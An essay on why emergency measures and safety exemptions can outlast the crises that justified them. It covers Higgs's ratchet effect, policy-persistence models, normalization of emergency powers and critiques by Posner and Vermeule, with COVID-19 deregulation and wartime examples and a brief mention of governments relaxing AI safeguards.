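# Emergency measures that outlast the crisis that justified them

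## What it means for an emergency measure to outlast its crisis

An emergency measure is a new power that a government takes, or a rule that it suspends, on the ground that a crisis such as a war or an epidemic requires it. The government presents the measure as temporary. Some of these measures end with the crisis, but others are still in force decades later. Scholars disagree about how common that is and what causes it. The best-known claim in the dispute is the economist Robert Higgs's ratchet effect, that government shrinks after a crisis but remains larger than it would have been without it. Hall (2025) and other contributors to a recent symposium apply this claim to fields from nuclear weapons to healthcare.

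The same problem now arises for artificial intelligence. In a geopolitical emergency, a government might relax the tests, access limits and release conditions that guard against harm from AI systems, call the change temporary, and then not restore the safeguards when the emergency ends.

A measure can outlast a crisis only if the crisis ends, and legal definitions of an emergency are based on the assumption that it will. The Congressional Research Service's *Definition of National Emergency under the National Emergencies Act* uses dictionary meanings to define an emergency as a sudden, unforeseen set of circumstances that endangers the nation and calls for prompt action to avert disaster. Five members of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, define a state of emergency as a temporary situation whose goal is the return to normal (Alivizatos, Bílková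 and colleagues, 2020, *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law*). They conclude that governments must end emergency measures when the exceptional situation is over and should not use them to bring in permanent changes. They add that a state of emergency is the wrong tool for threats that no modern society ever eradicates, such as common crime or sporadic terrorist attacks, though they concede that nobody can draw the line in the abstract. Rivalry between great powers can go on for generations, so when a government uses one to justify a measure, the crisis may never end and the measure may never count as having outlasted it.

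Even a crisis with a clear beginning can have several possible end dates. According to *The Fate of 'Never Needed' Regulations*, an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns for deregulation, 42 US states had by 2022 ended the COVID-19 emergency declarations under which they had relaxed medical licensing. The federal public health emergency lasted until May 11, 2023. A waiver still in force in January 2023 had therefore outlasted the crisis as dated by those state declarations, but not as dated by the federal one.

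### Controls and safety exemptions

An emergency control adds a restriction, such as price controls, rationing or identity cards. A safety exemption frees a firm, an agency or an activity from a protective rule. A crisis often brings both. During COVID-19, American officials ordered lockdowns, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute reports that federal, state and local authorities also loosened more than 800 regulations.

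Exemptions take several legal forms. Shoshana Weissmann and Philip Wallach sorted the early ones in Brookings' *Taking stock of COVID-19 deregulation*, three months into the pandemic. Some were waivers, official decisions not to apply a rule that stays on the books. The Department of Transportation, for example, freed truck drivers carrying relief supplies from some limits on working hours. Others were promises not to punish violations. In a memo of March 26, 2020, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it would not seek civil penalties from firms that failed to sample, monitor or report their pollution if the pandemic directly caused the failure. A legislature can also create a liability shield, which leaves a rule in place but limits the lawsuits that injured people may bring.

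Exemptions may be harder to end than controls. Ending a control removes a rule, and most of the people it burdened are glad of it. Ending an exemption restores a rule, so a firm that has reorganized its work in the meantime has to pay to comply again, while the people the rule protected may never have known it was gone. Much of the debate over emergencies depends on evidence about the growth of government, but that evidence bears only indirectly on exemptions, because a lasting exemption may leave the state with less to enforce, whereas a lasting control makes it larger.

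Emergency controls can provoke a reaction that leaves officials with less power than they had before the crisis. State legislatures adopted 191 bills on public health authority between January 2021 and May 2022, and all but 17 of them constrained that authority, according to research summarized by Stanford Law School.

### How a measure can end or last

In a hypothetical case, a country's law requires every metal press in a factory to have an interlock, a device that stops the press while a worker's hand is inside. Interlocks slow the work, so when war breaks out and the army needs shells, the labor ministry waives the rule in munitions plants for twelve months. The plants disconnect their interlocks and output rises.

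American law allows something similar. Section 16 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which OSHA publishes as *Variations, Tolerances, and Exemptions*, lets the secretary of labor grant exemptions from any or all of the act's provisions to avoid serious harm to the national defense. An exemption can last longer than six months only if the affected employees have been notified and given the chance of a hearing, so an American agency could not have kept the twelve-month waiver from them for its full term.

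In the thirteenth month the waiver may lapse. The interlock rule is the legal default, so it applies again if nobody acts, and the plants must reconnect the devices. A sunset clause similarly ends a statute on a set date unless the legislature acts. For example, the US Transportation Security Administration normally limits liquids in hand luggage to containers of 3.4 ounces, but during the pandemic it let each traveler carry a 12-ounce bottle of hand sanitizer. It had tied the allowance to the federal health emergency, so the old limit returned in May 2023 without a new decision by the agency.

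Suppose instead that the war drags on, or stops in an uneasy truce, and the ministry extends the waiver for a year, and then for another. Each extension is temporary, but after twenty of them few people in the plant have ever worked with an interlock. When a legislature moves a sunset date in this way, the act is called a reauthorization. Israel has had a state of emergency since 1948, and its parliament and government have regularly extended it. *Permanent Emergency*, a comparison of constitutional designs, gives two official reasons for the extensions: the view that the country has been constantly at war, and the wish to preserve directives that are valid only during a state of emergency. The second reason would still apply after a peace treaty, because ending an emergency that other rules depend on means replacing those rules.

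The legislature may also write the exemption into the factory act itself, with no expiry date. Colorado did this with a milder rule. It suspended its ban on takeaway alcohol during the pandemic, set the suspension to expire in 2025, and made the sales permanently legal in May 2024. Pluribus News reported in *9 ways Covid changed state health, safety net policy* that most health policy waivers ended with the federal emergency, but that legislatures in other states passed laws in 2023 to keep some of them.

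Sometimes the measure stays but the reason for it changes. After the war, the factory owners point out that foreign competitors run their presses without interlocks, and the ministry keeps the waiver to protect jobs. A column in the Concord Monitor (2026) gives an example from ancient Rome. The Lex Oppia of 215 BC limited the gold and finery that Roman women could own or wear, when the state had suffered terrible losses and needed money. After the danger had passed, the column argues, the law's defenders kept it as a means of moral control. The Romans repealed it in 195 BC. Because a new justification changes the argument for a measure and not its legal form, it can accompany either renewal or permanent law, and a researcher who reads only the statutes will miss it.

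Finally, the rule may return on paper while nobody enforces it. The waiver has lapsed and the interlock is compulsory again, but the ministry sent its inspectors to the army and never replaced them, so the presses still run without the interlock, as they did during the war.

US pollution enforcement during the pandemic comes close to a case of an emergency measure outlasting its crisis, though the evidence is mixed. Lawmakers, several states and the EPA's own inspector general criticized the agency's March 2020 memo relaxing enforcement, partly because it had no clear end date. The agency then set one, and *EPA's relaxed enforcement of pollution reporting due to COVID-19 ends in August* (Wilner, 2020) reported that the policy would expire at midnight on August 31. Inspections did not recover on that schedule. *Authorized State Hazardous Waste Program Inspections and Operations Were Impacted*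 (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2021) found that, in the year from March 2020, state inspections fell by 34 percent from the previous year at sites that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste, and by 47 percent at large producers of such waste. Inspectors also found fewer violations per visit. Visits to the treatment, storage and disposal sites were nearly back to normal by July 2020, but dropped again in October and stayed below historical levels through February 2021.

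The pandemic was still under way in February 2021, so those figures show enforcement lagging behind the rules during a crisis, not after one. The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, calculated that the EPA's own inspections averaged 18,755 a year from 2002 to 2017 and 10,110 a year from 2018 to 2021, with two of the lowest totals in the two years before the virus arrived. When the agency's enforcement chief, David Uhlmann, said in December 2023 that enforcement was back to where it had been before the pandemic (Newsday, 2023), he was comparing it with a period in which inspections had already declined steeply.

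### Why persistence is hard to measure

People remember the emergency measures they still live under and forget the ones that lapsed. A good example of this survivor bias comes from research on government agencies, which many political scientists once thought practically immortal. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman examined 421 agencies and found that only 27 had been terminated. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that Kaufman drew his sample from agencies that existed in 1923 and 1973, so it missed any that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis instead listed every agency in the federal government's official manual that began between 1946 and 1997, except advisory and a few other special bodies. Of these 426 agencies, 251 no longer existed by the end of 1997, which is 59 percent, although the article prints 62.

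Lewis suggested that older agencies seem durable partly because we forget the ones that vanished, such as the US Railroad Administration, which ran the railroads for the federal government in the First World War. Lewis's estimates also imply that temporary agencies, those set up for a limited task, faced three to four times the yearly risk of termination that other agencies did, with politics, war and unemployment held constant.

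Agencies are an imperfect stand-in for emergency measures. When Congress abolishes an agency, it usually hands the functions to another, as it did in 1995, when a new Surface Transportation Board took over what remained of the Interstate Commerce Commission's work. Counting abolished agencies therefore overstates how many powers ended. Often nobody has counted the measures themselves. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, nobody has yet compiled a full list of which of the 800 loosened rules came back. A collection of well-known measures that lasted cannot fill the gap. The political scientist Barbara Geddes argued in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* that researchers who pick their cases by the outcome they want to explain will tend to get the explanation wrong. Learning how often wartime waivers last would require listing every waiver when the government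 issued it and tracking each one until it ended.

Another difficulty is knowing what would have happened without the crisis. Weissmann and Wallach insisted on separating what happened during the pandemic from what happened because of it. Their main example is the loosening of tailpipe emission standards, which the Trump administration announced at the end of March 2020. The administration had pursued the change for years, though some observers saw it as a crisis measure. It was hurrying because a new Congress could easily cancel any rule finished too late in the year. The interlock rule could raise the same problem. If the owners had been about to win its repeal when war broke out, we learn little about emergencies from its absence ten years later.

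Economists have had a similar, larger-scale argument about Sweden. Tyler Cowen observed that the Swedish state grew large although the country fought in neither world war, and Bryan Caplan replied that Sweden's budget had soared in wartime too. Cowen answered, in the comments on Econlib (2014), that the wartime rise had not moved Sweden off its longer-run trend. If he is right, Swedish government was bigger after the wars than before them, but no bigger than it would have been without them, and Higgs's claim is about the latter comparison. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule raise the same objection for the United States, arguing in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) that long-term technological and demographic change explains the rise of presidential power more plausibly than a succession of crises does.

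Some emergency measures last because they turned out to be good policy, so lasting is not in itself a fault. In *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), Posner and Vermeule credit American emergencies with the emancipation of the slaves, Social Security and the income tax. They adopt the scholar Mark Tushnet's account of two ways lasting change can happen. A crisis can supply information, as when the attacks of September 11, 2001 showed that airline security procedures wrongly assumed hijackers would not kill themselves and could not fly the plane. A crisis can also loosen political constraints, so that leaders enact what they already wanted. Tushnet worried about the second, since politicians can exploit a frightened public. Posner and Vermeule reply that politicians use tricks in quiet times too, and that an emergency can dislodge an unjust status quo. Contributors to Lawfare, a website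 on national security law, take a middle position. They would accept lasting reform through emergency powers only in stable democracies with strong courts, and only when a severe crisis from outside has mobilized the public behind the reform.

The argument from information needs care when applied to safety exemptions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute defends the larger sanitizer bottles by noting that no terrorist attack involved one in the three years they were allowed. Yet many safety rules guard against events so rare that three years without one would be likely with or without the rule. The wartime factories would offer better evidence, because press injuries are common enough to count. If injuries did not rise after the ministry waived the interlock rule, it would have a fair case for dropping the rule for good, but only if it had kept collecting honest accident records.

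## The case that crises leave permanent changes

Robert Higgs made the fullest case for this view in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the American federal government grew through wars and depressions. Higgs, a libertarian, regards most of that growth as a loss of freedom. On the book's last page, which the blogger Lanke (2014) quotes in *Crisis and Leviathan by Robert Higgs*, Higgs predicts that great crises will come again and that governments "almost certainly will gain new powers" when they do.

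### The phases of the ratchet

Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, restated the theory in five phases. Before the crisis, government grows at its ordinary pace. When the crisis comes, it expands quickly. Officials then run the programs they have started, a phase Higgs calls maturity. As the danger fades, they give up some of the new powers (retrenchment). Ordinary growth then resumes from a higher level.

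To illustrate the theory, suppose an index of the size of government stands at 100 before a war and would have reached 110 ten years later without one. The war drives the index up to 160, and it falls back to 125 by the end of the ten years. The ratchet effect is the 15 points between 125 and 110, since the other 10 points of growth would have happened without the war.

Higgs explains the expansion by comparing politics to a river full of logs. In ordinary times, nearly every important proposal has organized opponents strong enough to block it, so the proposals jam. In a crisis, a frightened public demands that officials do something, usually without knowing what, and interest groups drop their objections to one another's plans in return for getting their own. Many of these plans are older than the crisis, but on this account the crisis is still the reason they are adopted. Higgs describes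 the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 as mostly a collection of provisions that the Justice Department had long wanted, and the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 as mostly subsidy schemes that farm lobbies had long sought.

Higgs thinks crises have this effect only when most people already look to government for rescue. In the passages that Lanke quotes, Higgs contrasts the Depression of the 1930s with the hard times of the 1890s, when the prevailing view was that economic distress was none of the federal government's business. Washington took no interest then in work relief or in propping up farm prices, although it intervened vigorously against labor unrest in Chicago.

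Retrenchment begins because the public expects it. Crisis measures burden ordinary people, who lose patience once the danger seems past. The people who gained from the measures resist, and they are better organized. Higgs calls their alliances "iron triangles", made up of the legislative committees that oversee a program, the bureau that runs it and the private interests that profit from it. He adds that people fight harder to keep a benefit than to win it in the first place.

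Officials can try to keep positions that a crisis created by naming a new threat. In 1945 American commanders expected military spending to fall from a wartime peak of more than 40 percent of national output to about 1 percent, as in 1940, and hundreds of generals and admirals faced retirement. Higgs is not surprised that they saw an immediate need for large forces to face the Soviet Union. Anyone who thinks the Soviet threat to the United States was real will find this example less convincing than he does. His examples of agencies that changed their mission are clearer. The War Finance Corporation, which had steered capital to war industries during the First World War, financed exports to Europe afterwards. The Emergency Fleet Corporation kept building merchant ships after the armistice and became a government-owned shipping line.

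### Why Higgs counts more than spending

Economists usually measure government by its spending as a share of national output. In *Government Growth*, Higgs argues that this captures government's size but not its scope (the number of matters it tries to influence) or its power (its ability to compel people). The three can grow at different times. The Social Security Act of 1935 immediately enlarged the government's scope and power but had no major effect on federal spending for another two decades.

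The figures in Hall and Yonk's *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (2025) diverge even more. Federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, while the Federal Register, the daily publication of agency rules and notices, grew from about 9,500 pages in 1950 to 90,402 in 2023. Page counts are a poor guide to safety exemptions, though, because a notice that relaxes a rule also adds pages.

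Higgs also ranks the changes a crisis can bring by how useful they are to the people who want them to last. New officials are the easiest to install and replace. A new policy lasts longer because it soon has beneficiaries, and a new agency is better still because it gives those beneficiaries allies inside the government. President Nixon set up a Federal Energy Office during the energy crisis of 1973. Congress gave it a statutory basis the next year, and by 1977 it had grown into the Department of Energy. A statute is harder to remove than an agency's policy, since a few determined legislators can block a repeal. Supreme Court decisions are the hardest to undo, and rulings from the First World War in favor of rent control and conscription still carry legal weight.

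Higgs considers changed beliefs more important than any of these. He argues that Americans saw the Depression end under Roosevelt, concluded that Roosevelt's policies had ended it, and became readier to accept government direction of the economy. He thinks they were wrong about the cause, but his theory requires only that they believed Roosevelt's policies had worked. Because the theory includes beliefs, precedents and powers, it covers changes that do not appear in budgets. It is also hard to test statistically, since nobody has yearly data on any of the three.

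### The displacement effect

Peacock and Wiseman had made a similar argument a quarter of a century earlier, based only on government spending. In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), they found that this spending rose from 9 percent of national product in 1890 to 37 percent in 1955. It rose in jumps, peaking in years of war or preparation for war and settling after each world war at a higher level than before.

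Peacock and Wiseman argue that people want more public services than they are willing to pay taxes for. In settled times, people's idea of a tolerable tax changes little, which holds spending down. A great war makes them accept taxes they would have refused in peace. Once the war is over, they are used to the new rates, and the government can spend the money on things it had wanted before. Peacock and Wiseman call this the displacement effect and compare it to a saddle, which is harder to get onto a horse than to keep there. They also describe an "inspection effect", in which a war reveals neglected problems. For example, the bombing of British cities forced the state to replace voluntary hospital services, and the National Health Service followed.

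The pattern of peaks and plateaus remained when the authors allowed for population and prices, and when they removed war pensions, interest on war debt and finally all defense spending. Unemployment in the 1930s produced no lasting shift. They did not claim that upheavals inevitably raise spending, and they conceded that nobody can know what Britain would have spent without the wars. Their account also applies to a period in which the state was already growing.

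A society's idea of tolerable risk might shift in the same way as its idea of tolerable taxation. Workers who would have struck over a missing safety guard on a press in peacetime may accept the danger while soldiers are dying for lack of shells, and may go on accepting it afterwards. Peacock and Wiseman did not study this, and it is less certain than the tax case, because a government that keeps wartime taxes also has the revenue to win voters over.

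### Crises that run together

Higgs's diagram shows one crisis with normal times on either side. Several papers in a 2025 symposium on his theory, published in a journal he used to edit, examine what happens when crises overlap. According to Hall and Yonk's introduction, Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall attribute the rise of the American nuclear arsenal to "compounded" crises, first Nazi Germany and then a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. In such a sequence, the second crisis can be a reason to keep what the government created during the first.

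Yonk and Alec Stamm extend the idea to two rival countries and apply it to relations between the United States and China since the 1970s. When one country expands its military or economic reach, the other treats this as a crisis and expands in response, which alarms the first country in turn. Neither side reaches a quiet period in which it could cut back, so Yonk and Stamm expect ratchets between rivals to be stronger and last longer than those that follow a single shock. If they are right, an exemption that a government grants because of such a rivalry is unlikely to end by itself. The model does not rule out a deliberate end, though. Rivals can sign agreements, and Coyne and Hall themselves set out to explain why nuclear arsenals began to shrink in the mid-1960s.

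The symposium's evidence from COVID-19 is weaker. Elisha Denkyirah and Raymond March argue that Operation Warp Speed, the American program that paid companies to develop vaccines quickly, shows signs of a ratchet. Their evidence is that the federal government kept funding COVID-19 vaccines after the emergency, although far fewer people were taking them. But the virus was still circulating, and a government might reasonably buy vaccines against it for the same reasons it buys flu vaccines.

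### Firms that have adapted to an exemption

The argument so far concerns a state that grows, whereas a safety exemption usually gives officials less to do. One passage that Lanke quotes does describe a suspended rule, when the government shelved antitrust prosecutions during the Second World War at the military's insistence. Much of Higgs's reasoning still applies to exemptions, because it depends on what people will do to keep a gain, and a firm that no longer has to obey a costly rule has a gain to keep. The part of the theory about officials is weaker here, because an exemption creates few jobs that depend on it. But an exemption also causes none of the daily irritation that makes people impatient for rationing to end.

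Policies are usually said to last because interest groups form to defend them. In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris (1995) pointed out that this explanation is incomplete. A group strong enough to keep a policy should have been strong enough to get it in the first place, so the policy would exist today even without the past crisis. The explanation also needs a reason why having had the policy makes its beneficiaries fight harder for it. Coate and Morris argued that beneficiaries make investments in response to the policy, which give them more to lose if it ends.

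The munitions plants with the waived interlock rule are an example. At first a company has only disconnected its interlocks, and losing the waiver would cost it 2 million a year. Once it rebuilds its production line around faster presses, losing the waiver would cost it 8 million. The workers' union is willing to spend 5 million to get the rule back. If the renewal decision comes in the first year, before the rebuilding, the union can outspend the company and end the waiver, but in the second year the company can outspend the union and keep it, even though the presses are as dangerous as they were in the first.

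The figures of 2 and 8 million follow from the model's structure. Suppose the old line earns 10 million a year. The rebuilt line earns 15 million while the waiver lasts but would earn only 6 million if the rule returned, and conversion costs 3 million in either direction.

- A company that has not rebuilt can earn 12 million next year with a waiver (15 less 3 for rebuilding) and 10 million without one. The waiver is worth 2 million to it.
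- A company that has rebuilt can earn 15 million with a waiver. Without one, its best choice is to spend 3 million on converting back and then earn 10 million, which leaves 7. The waiver is worth 8 million to it.

The difference of 6 million is twice the cost of conversion, and Coate and Morris show that this holds generally in their model. The company has already paid to convert, and it would now have to pay to convert back. If conversion cost nothing, past policy would not influence present policy.

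In their model, unlike the example, nobody lobbies against the firm. But the politician cares about the country's total wealth as well as personal gain, so the firm has to offer enough to make up for the wealth the policy destroys. Suppose press injuries under the waiver cost workers and their families 13 million a year, and the politician values a dollar in hand as highly as a dollar for the country. Renewing the waiver for a company that has not rebuilt would make the country 11 million poorer, and the company would offer at most 2 million, so the politician refuses. Once the company has rebuilt, renewal would make the country only 5 million poorer, because restoring the rule would mean paying to convert back. The company will pay up to 8 million, so the politician agrees.

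The company anticipates this. If it gets a waiver in the first year and rebuilds, it earns 30 million over two years, less 3 million for the rebuilding and 5 million for the politician. That leaves 22 million, compared with 20 million if it keeps the old line. Without a waiver in the first year, rebuilding would bring in only 13 million, so the company would not do it. The government therefore grants a waiver in the second year if and only if it granted one in the first.

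Exemptions should therefore last longest where firms have to invest to use them. A firm that has only stopped taking water samples can resume compliance more cheaply than one that has rebuilt a factory. An official who foresees that a one-year waiver will be hard to end may also refuse it even when it would have benefited everyone, which Coate and Morris call a political failure. They also argue that a lender such as the World Bank can end a policy for good by paying a government to drop it for a short time, since firms then move out of the favored business and lose interest in the favor. Similarly, if the labor ministry enforced the interlock rule for even a year, companies would convert their lines back and have much less reason to pay for another waiver.

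The result depends on the politician caring about both the country's wealth and the money from selling waivers. One who cared only about the country's wealth would refuse the renewal, and one who cared only about money would sell a waiver whether or not there had been one before. The result also depends on citizens being unable to organize. Coate and Morris acknowledge that the harmful policy would not survive if citizens could bid against the firm. The theory also applies to emergency controls, such as when a tariff outlives a war because factories have grown up under its protection. But many of the people a control harms usually know that it harms them.

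### Scattered victims and quiet years

The victims of an exemption often cannot organize, because each one's expected loss is small. Suppose a wartime waiver saves a chemical company 8 million a year by letting it vent a gas it used to capture, and the gas raises the yearly risk of death by one in 100,000 for the 400,000 people who live nearby. On average, four of them will die of it each year. If each resident would pay 100 a year to be free of the risk, the harm comes to 40 million, five times what the company saves. Yet few people would spend a week lobbying over a loss of 100, and the four who will die do not know who they are. Higgs observes that politicians avoid decisions that spread a benefit thinly and concentrate the cost on a few, because those few will fight hard. Ending the waiver would be such a decision. Press operators are better placed to organize than the chemical company's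 neighbors, since they can see the missing fingers and may have a union.

War also tends to put the gains in few hands. According to figures from Higgs that Lanke quotes, a hundred firms received two-thirds of American war business in the Second World War, and thirty-three of them received about half. A small group can agree on a joint campaign more easily than a large one, in which each firm hopes the others will pay. The military also gains from the exemption because it gets faster deliveries. These parties seldom argue from profit alone. According to Hall and Yonk's summary, Mikayla Novak's paper in the symposium describes how people who benefit from crisis measures combine self-interest with moral argument. A company might well defend its waiver as something owed to the troops.

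The victims' case weakens further if nothing goes wrong for a while. Suppose a safety rule is meant to halve the yearly chance of a serious explosion, from 4 percent to 2 percent. The government suspends it, and five years pass without an explosion. The chance of that is about 82 percent if the rule had been halving the danger, and about 90 percent if the rule was useless and the danger was 2 percent all along. Someone who began with even odds that the rule worked should still put the chance at 47 percent, but most people would lower their estimate much more.

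In *Emergency's Challenges* (Gross, 2020), the legal scholar Oren Gross writes that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall or imagine one. He is mainly concerned with terrorism, where vivid memories make people overestimate the danger, but he notes that a lack of memories can make them underestimate it. When a safety rule has worked for decades, few people remember the accidents it was meant to prevent.

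*Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) gives a British example of how people can become less worried about losing a legal protection when no disaster follows. In 1988 the government limited the right to silence in Northern Ireland because, it said, terrorists were abusing it, but the limits applied to all criminal suspects. In 1994 Parliament extended almost identical provisions to other parts of the United Kingdom. Gross argues that by then the public had begun to accept that the right could be limited without grave harm to the country's democratic character. He also reports that critics objected more strongly in 1994 than in 1988, but the government had a comfortable majority and the main opposition party abstained.

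Quiet years also help to preserve emergency controls. If no attack follows the introduction of new airport checks, people may credit the checks, much as Americans in Higgs's account credited Roosevelt. But the checks annoy travelers every day, whereas a suspended safety rule annoys nobody until there is an accident. An accident can then quickly reverse public opinion by giving people the vivid memory they lacked. Exemptions that persist for lack of such a memory may therefore last a long time and end suddenly.

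### Lost inspectors, records and skills

Ending an exemption may require a government to rebuild the means of enforcing the original rule, whereas ending a price control can be as simple as closing an office. Gross writes that as emergency laws pile up, a legal system comes to rely on the structures that support them and loses its normal supports, which makes the return to normality harder. He is thinking of legislation, but safety rules also need support. The ministry needs inspectors who know what a working interlock looks like, manufacturers have to keep making the devices, and foremen have to know how to maintain output while using them. After ten years of waivers, the inspectors may have retired and the manufacturers may have closed, so the ministry could be unable to enforce the rule for years even if it restored it in a day.

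Higgs calls neglect of enforcement an old way for regulators to gut a regulation that formally remains in force, and he notes that new officeholders can do this without any change in the law. The slow recovery of American hazardous waste inspections during the pandemic suggests that enforcement can also weaken for practical reasons, without anyone intending it.

The loss of records matters most, because it supports the argument that quiet years show a safeguard isn't needed. If the inspectors who used to count press injuries have gone, the official number of injuries will fall whether or not the presses have become more dangerous. Companies can then cite the figures as evidence that the interlocks were unnecessary, and the union has only its members' word to dispute them. Emergency controls, by contrast, usually create records. To ration petrol, a government has to measure how much people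 use, and its critics can use the same data to argue against the program.

### Normalization

People may also stop thinking of an emergency measure as exceptional. Gross calls this the normalization of the extraordinary and describes several ways it happens. Legislators renew temporary laws and eventually make them permanent. Officials who have worked with fewer restraints do not want the restraints back, and they begin to use emergency powers for matters far from the original danger. Israeli governments, for example, had a power to issue emergency regulations that they used sparingly until the 1973 war but almost routinely from 1974, in labor disputes and monetary matters.

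Gross compares emergency measures to a drug taken too often, so that each new crisis seems to need a stronger dose. Officials judge the first measure against normal law and the next one against the first. The labor ministry's second request, perhaps to let tired operators work sixteen-hour shifts on presses that already lack interlocks, would look like a small change from current practice, although it would be a large change from prewar law.

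Gross's most striking case is a set of regulations that Britain imposed on Palestine in 1945. Jewish lawyers there condemned them as a danger to life and freedom, but the new state of Israel kept them in 1948. In 1951 Menachem Begin, then leader of the opposition, called them Nazi and tyrannical. Years later Begin's own government reformed the powers of detention, but said in its official commentary on the bill that a state under siege could not give up special measures. Nearly all of the regulations were still in force when Gross wrote in 2003. The case also shows the limits of the idea, because Israel had fought several wars in the meantime, and Begin may have changed position as much because of the danger and the responsibility of office as from habit.

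Nearly all of this evidence concerns powers that governments use against people. Gross's 2003 article covers only violent crises, not economic crises or natural disasters. Safety exemptions may become normal even more easily, because people under an emergency control continue to feel it, whereas workers hired after an exemption began never worked under the original rule. However, no police force or intelligence agency is likely to defend a safety exemption as it would its own powers.

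Writers who share this pessimism disagree about sunset clauses. Higgs wants every emergency measure to expire within about two years, because interest groups will spend less to obtain something that they may soon lose. Gross thinks such clauses only briefly slow the process by which emergency measures become normal. France gives his view some support. According to *Permanent Emergency*, parliament wrote several emergency powers into ordinary law in 2017, when the country's emergency laws were about to expire. Coate and Morris's reasoning suggests that the choice of expiry date matters. Companies would spend up to 2 million to extend a waiver that expires before they have rebuilt their production lines, but up to 8 million if it expires a year later.

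## The case against a general tendency, and the statistical tests

Higgs, Gross, and Coate and Morris explain how a particular measure can outlast a crisis, but it does not follow that crises in general push law and government in one direction. The best-known argument against such a tendency is Posner and Vermeule's *Accommodating Emergencies*, which defends American judges for deferring to the executive more in most major wars than in peacetime. Civil libertarians object that frightened people support bad policies and that the powers remain afterwards. The second objection is a ratchet theory, but a narrower one than Higgs's, since it concerns only constitutional protections and presidential power, not the whole of government. Posner and Vermeule argue that it has conceptual, institutional, psychological and normative problems.

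### Four objections to the ratchet

The conceptual problem is choosing a baseline. A power that stays above its pre-crisis level may still be at the right level if the crisis revealed a greater danger. Posner and Vermeule reckoned that the September 11 attacks raised the expected benefit of better airline security from hundreds of lives to thousands. Vermeule (2008) later described a "rational legislature" as one that updates its estimate of a risk as the evidence warrants and delegates power to the executive accordingly. By this standard, a ratchet exists only if powers grow beyond what such a legislature would grant.

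The standard is clear but hard to apply. Suppose the interlock rule in the munitions plants prevents injuries worth 13 million a year. The rule costs the army 20 million a year in lost shells during fighting, and 5 million a year in slower work during peace. A rational legislature would waive the rule in war and restore it in peace. In an uneasy truce, the answer depends on the chance that fighting will resume. At 60 percent, the rule's expected cost is 14 million, and keeping the waiver is reasonable. At 20 percent, the expected cost is 8 million, and the rule should return. Someone who knows only that the waiver is still in force cannot tell whether it is still justified. The government has the best information about the enemy, but it also has an interest in keeping the waiver because it wants the shells.

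The institutional objection to a general tendency is that it lacks a mechanism that would let powers rise but stop them from falling. A legislature that grants a waiver out of fear can withdraw it once the fear has passed. Coate and Morris argued that interest groups alone do not explain why it would fail to do so. Their own explanation is investment by firms, which fits a company that has rebuilt its factory around a policy much better than a president who has gained a power.

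In *The NSA Surveillance Controversy* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2013), Austen Givens suggested one reason anti-terrorism laws persist. If a politician gets such a law repealed and an attack follows within a week, voters will blame that politician, whether or not the repeal contributed. Leaving an unnecessary law in place carries no such risk. The history of the PATRIOT Act is at least consistent with this. The FBI issued about 8,000 national security letters in 2000 and 56,000 in 2004. These letters demand records without a judge's approval. Presidents of both parties also renewed provisions that were due to expire. But the threat of terrorism continued too, and the first explanation Givens lists is that such laws last because they work.

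The effect of fear of blame is less predictable with safety exemptions. Voters may blame an official for restoring the interlock rule if shells then run short, or for keeping the waiver if a press crushes a worker's hand. The official will probably worry more about whichever danger is in the news.

Posner and Vermeule also think the ratchet theory makes implausible assumptions about how rational people are when they consent to emergency changes. Anyone who expects a waiver to outlast the war has a reason to oppose it, or to demand conditions, at the outset. This is a good objection if the people who consent are also the people burdened, but often they are not. The legal scholar David Cole, who later reviewed Posner and Vermeule's book critically, argued in *Enemy Aliens* that governments tend to impose security measures on foreigners first and extend them to citizens afterwards. Most voters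 can accept the first step without giving up anything themselves, just as they can accept a waiver that affects metal press operators.

The psychological question is whether people adapt to emergency measures, as Peacock and Wiseman's account of taxes and Gross's account of normalization both assume. Even if they do, adaptation alone does not produce a ratchet, because people could also get used to living without the measures. Posner and Vermeule point out that people also adapt to bad arrangements in quiet times, and that an emergency can disrupt that adaptation. During the Second World War, for example, the American government encouraged women to work in crucial industries, with large effects on relations between the sexes afterwards. If people accept whatever they are used to, their acceptance is poor evidence that either the old rule or the new one is good.

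The normative problem is that a lasting change may be an improvement. Posner and Vermeule observe that governments have often extended the vote during or after wars, because it was hard to refuse soldiers a say in running the nation they were expected to fight for. Colonized peoples similarly demanded autonomy in return for their part in a colonial power's war. Posner and Vermeule conclude that the interests of elites and ordinary people converge in wartime, and that emergency policies are therefore no worse than others and often better.

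Tushnet (2004), in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*, agreed with them that the evidence for ratchets was weak. Like Higgs, Tushnet thinks crises let officials enact what they already wanted, and adds that officials are likely to exaggerate the threat to win support. Higgs and Tushnet differ on whether this creates a general tendency, because in Tushnet's theory the direction of change depends on who holds office when the crisis comes.

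Posner and Vermeule's optimism seems least justified for safety exemptions. Soldiers could bargain for the vote because the state needed them. A wartime government also needs press operators, who can strike. It does not need the people who live downwind of a chemical plant, and their interests may not align with anyone else's.

Posner and Vermeule are equally skeptical of the opposite theory, that successive emergencies leave liberty better protected. They note that individual rights may have grown over the same long period as presidential power, which would be hard to reconcile with the view that crises steadily erode rights, but they do not attribute the growth to crises.

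### Sweden and the technology of government

Tyler Cowen, whose argument Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, objects to Higgs's account of the growth of the state as a whole. His main example is Sweden, where the state grew even though the country avoided the world wars and had a relatively mild depression in the 1930s. He also notes that many Western governments were already growing before 1914, and that many grew quickly in the 1970s, after a decade of relative calm and prosperity. The ratchet is much stronger in the twentieth century than before, although earlier centuries had many wars.

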